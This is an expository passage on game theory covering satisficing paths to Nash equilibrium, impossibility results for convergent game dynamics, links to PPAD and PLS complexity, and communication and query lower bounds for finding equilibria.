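Regret testing follows a principle of "win, stay; lose, shift". *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) defines a satisficing path as a sequence of mixed profiles in which any player who is already best-responding keeps the same strategy in the next step. The other players may switch to any strategy. "Satisficing" here does not mean settling for one of the k best actions. The paper proves that in every finite n-player game, there is a satisficing path from any starting profile to a Nash equilibrium in at most n moves.

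The path reaches equilibrium by first making more players dissatisfied. Suppose both players in matching pennies show heads. Row wins and must stay, while Column is free to move. Column switches to showing heads a quarter of the time. Row now loses on average by showing heads, and Column would still do better by always showing tails. Since both are dissatisfied, both may change strategy, and they move to the equilibrium together.

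With more players, there may come a point where some players are still satisfied, and so cannot move, but no further player can be made dissatisfied. The dissatisfied players then jump to an equilibrium of the smaller game in which the satisfied players' strategies stay fixed. Yongacoglu and colleagues show that there are profiles arbitrarily close to this new one at which the satisfied players remain satisfied. By continuity, they are also satisfied at the new profile, so it is an equilibrium of the whole game.

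The theorem proves that a path exists but gives no method for finding it. In the last step, several players switch at once to an equilibrium that someone must already have computed. Random exploration will not reach that equilibrium exactly, because a draw from a continuous range has probability zero of landing on any particular mixed strategy. A practical algorithm therefore needs a tolerance, so that players stay put when they are within ε of a best response. Whether paths always exist under that rule is an open question, since the rule also restricts who may move. Earlier work had proved that such paths exist in two-player games and in symmetric games.

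The theorem requires mixed strategies. In the three-by-three game with actions A, B and C, no satisficing path of pure profiles reaches (C,C) from any other profile. With mixed strategies, Column can leave (A,A) by playing A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. Both players are then dissatisfied, so both can switch to C.

### When players may use everyone's payoffs

Dropping the uncoupled condition does not remove every obstacle. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, considered all continuous, deterministic rules under which the next profile depends only on the current one. The players may know the whole game. The rule must leave every Nash equilibrium where it is, and there must be a continuous quantity that falls whenever play is away from equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. They proved that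 no such rule exists for this game:

| | Column: left | Column: centre | Column: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Row: bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game has six pure equilibria: top–left, top–right, middle–right, middle–centre, bottom–centre and bottom–left. Each differs from the next, and the last from the first, in one player's action. That player is indifferent between the two actions, so every mixture of them is also an equilibrium, and the equilibria form a closed loop.

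A convergent rule would carry the whole space of mixed profiles into a thin tube around this loop without moving the loop. This is impossible for the same reason as in the cube example in the section on local equilibrium.

Requiring a falling quantity is stronger than requiring play to reach an equilibrium from every starting point. Suppose the rim of a disc consists of equilibria, and play that starts inside the disc drifts upwards until it reaches the rim. Play then ends at an equilibrium from every starting point. But a tiny nudge at the bottom of the rim sends play across the disc to the top, and more tiny nudges can move it along the rim back to the bottom. No quantity can fall throughout the crossing and have the same value everywhere on the rim. Some rules do converge in this fragile sense for the game above, so the theorem rules out only convergence that survives small errors.

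Relaxing the target to ε-equilibrium does not by itself restore convergence. For small ε, the ε-equilibria of this game form a thickened loop that still has a hole. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) shows by calculation that, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the hole survives up to at least ε = 0.09 and closes before 0.12. The hole also survives slight changes to all 18 payoffs, so for small enough ε the impossibility holds on a set of games with positive measure, and randomly drawn payoffs can produce such a game. The impossibility result for exact equilibrium, by contrast, relies on a game with precise ties.

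This result requires the rule to stop at every ε-equilibrium, which is a strong condition because a player whose regret is just below ε still has a reason to move. Milionis and colleagues also give a rule that converges to exact equilibria, which are ε-equilibria too, in any nondegenerate game, meaning one without the numerical coincidences that create such loops. Almost all the altered games are nondegenerate. The rule picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it at a speed proportional to the sum of the players' regrets, so it stops early if it meets another equilibrium on the way. In these games, then, a rule can reach an ε-equilibrium if it doesn't have to stop at every one.

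The straight-line rule requires finding an equilibrium before play begins. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, argue that this kind of difficulty is unavoidable. If a program could quickly compute the rule's direction at any profile, one call would give a line through an equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium on a given line takes polynomial time, so every problem in PPAD would have a fast algorithm.

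They also proved that if any convergent rule had a fast program for computing its next step and another for computing a quantity that improves at every step, finding an equilibrium would be a local search problem, and all of PPAD would lie inside PLS. Most complexity theorists doubt that it does.

For convergent rules without such a quantity, Biggar and colleagues conjecture that a fast program for the next step would also imply fast algorithms for all of PPAD. The known hardness of finding equilibria does not prove this, because each step could be easy to compute while the number of steps is exponential. Querying the rule at many profiles and working out an equilibrium from the answers probably won't prove it either, because at any polynomial number of profiles a convergent rule can take tiny steps in the direction of Nash's 1951 map, which can be computed without the rule.

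### How much information the players must exchange

Uncoupled players initially know only their own payoffs, so they must learn about the others' through play. Counting the bits they need to exchange gives a lower bound on how long any uncoupled procedure takes, without relying on unproved assumptions such as the hardness of PPAD.

A small construction explains the bound for pure equilibria. Two players, Row and Column, each have a secret set of cells in an n-by-n table. Row can choose a row of the table and Column can choose a column, or either can instead choose one of two extra actions, heads and tails.

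- If both choose lines, each earns 2 if the cell where they meet is in their own set and 0 otherwise.
- If only one does, that player earns 0 and the other earns 1.
- If neither does, they play matching pennies, and the winner earns 2 and the loser 1.

The pure equilibria are the cells in both sets. At every other profile, some player has a regret of at least 1, so allowing a tolerance below half the payoff range adds no equilibria. By a classic theorem about comparing secret sets, finding a cell in both sets takes on the order of n² bits of communication in the worst case, even if the players may randomise. With n = 1,000, that is on the order of a million bits. Each round of play reveals about 20 bits, so the players need on the order of 50,000 rounds.

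Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour proved in 2010 that the number of bits players must exchange to reach a pure Nash equilibrium, or an exact mixed one, can grow exponentially with the number of players. For correlated equilibrium, it grows only polynomially.

The communication bounds for approximate mixed equilibria came later. Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2017 that, for some small constant ε, the communication needed to find an ε-approximate mixed equilibrium is exponential in the number of players, and in two-player games is at least a fixed power of the number of actions n. Mika Göös and Rubinstein then raised the two-player bound to nearly n² bits, so for that ε the players can do little better than send each other their whole payoff tables.

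A query bound is the minimum number of action profiles an algorithm must examine, where each query reveals the payoffs at one profile. Query bounds apply directly to players who learn only from the payoffs they receive, because each round of play is one query. Babichenko proved that, for small constant ε and n players with two actions each, finding a well-supported ε-equilibrium takes a number of queries exponential in n. Xi Chen, Yu Cheng and Bo Tang proved a lower bound exponential in n/log n for ordinary ε-equilibrium.

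Two players need little communication to reach an approximate equilibrium with a larger tolerance. In the three-step algorithm for ε = 1/2, Row announces an action, Column announces a best response to it, and Row works out the rest alone. This takes 20 bits when each player has 1,000 actions. Artur Czumaj and colleagues showed that players with n actions each can reach ε = 0.382 with a number of bits that grows only as a power of log n.
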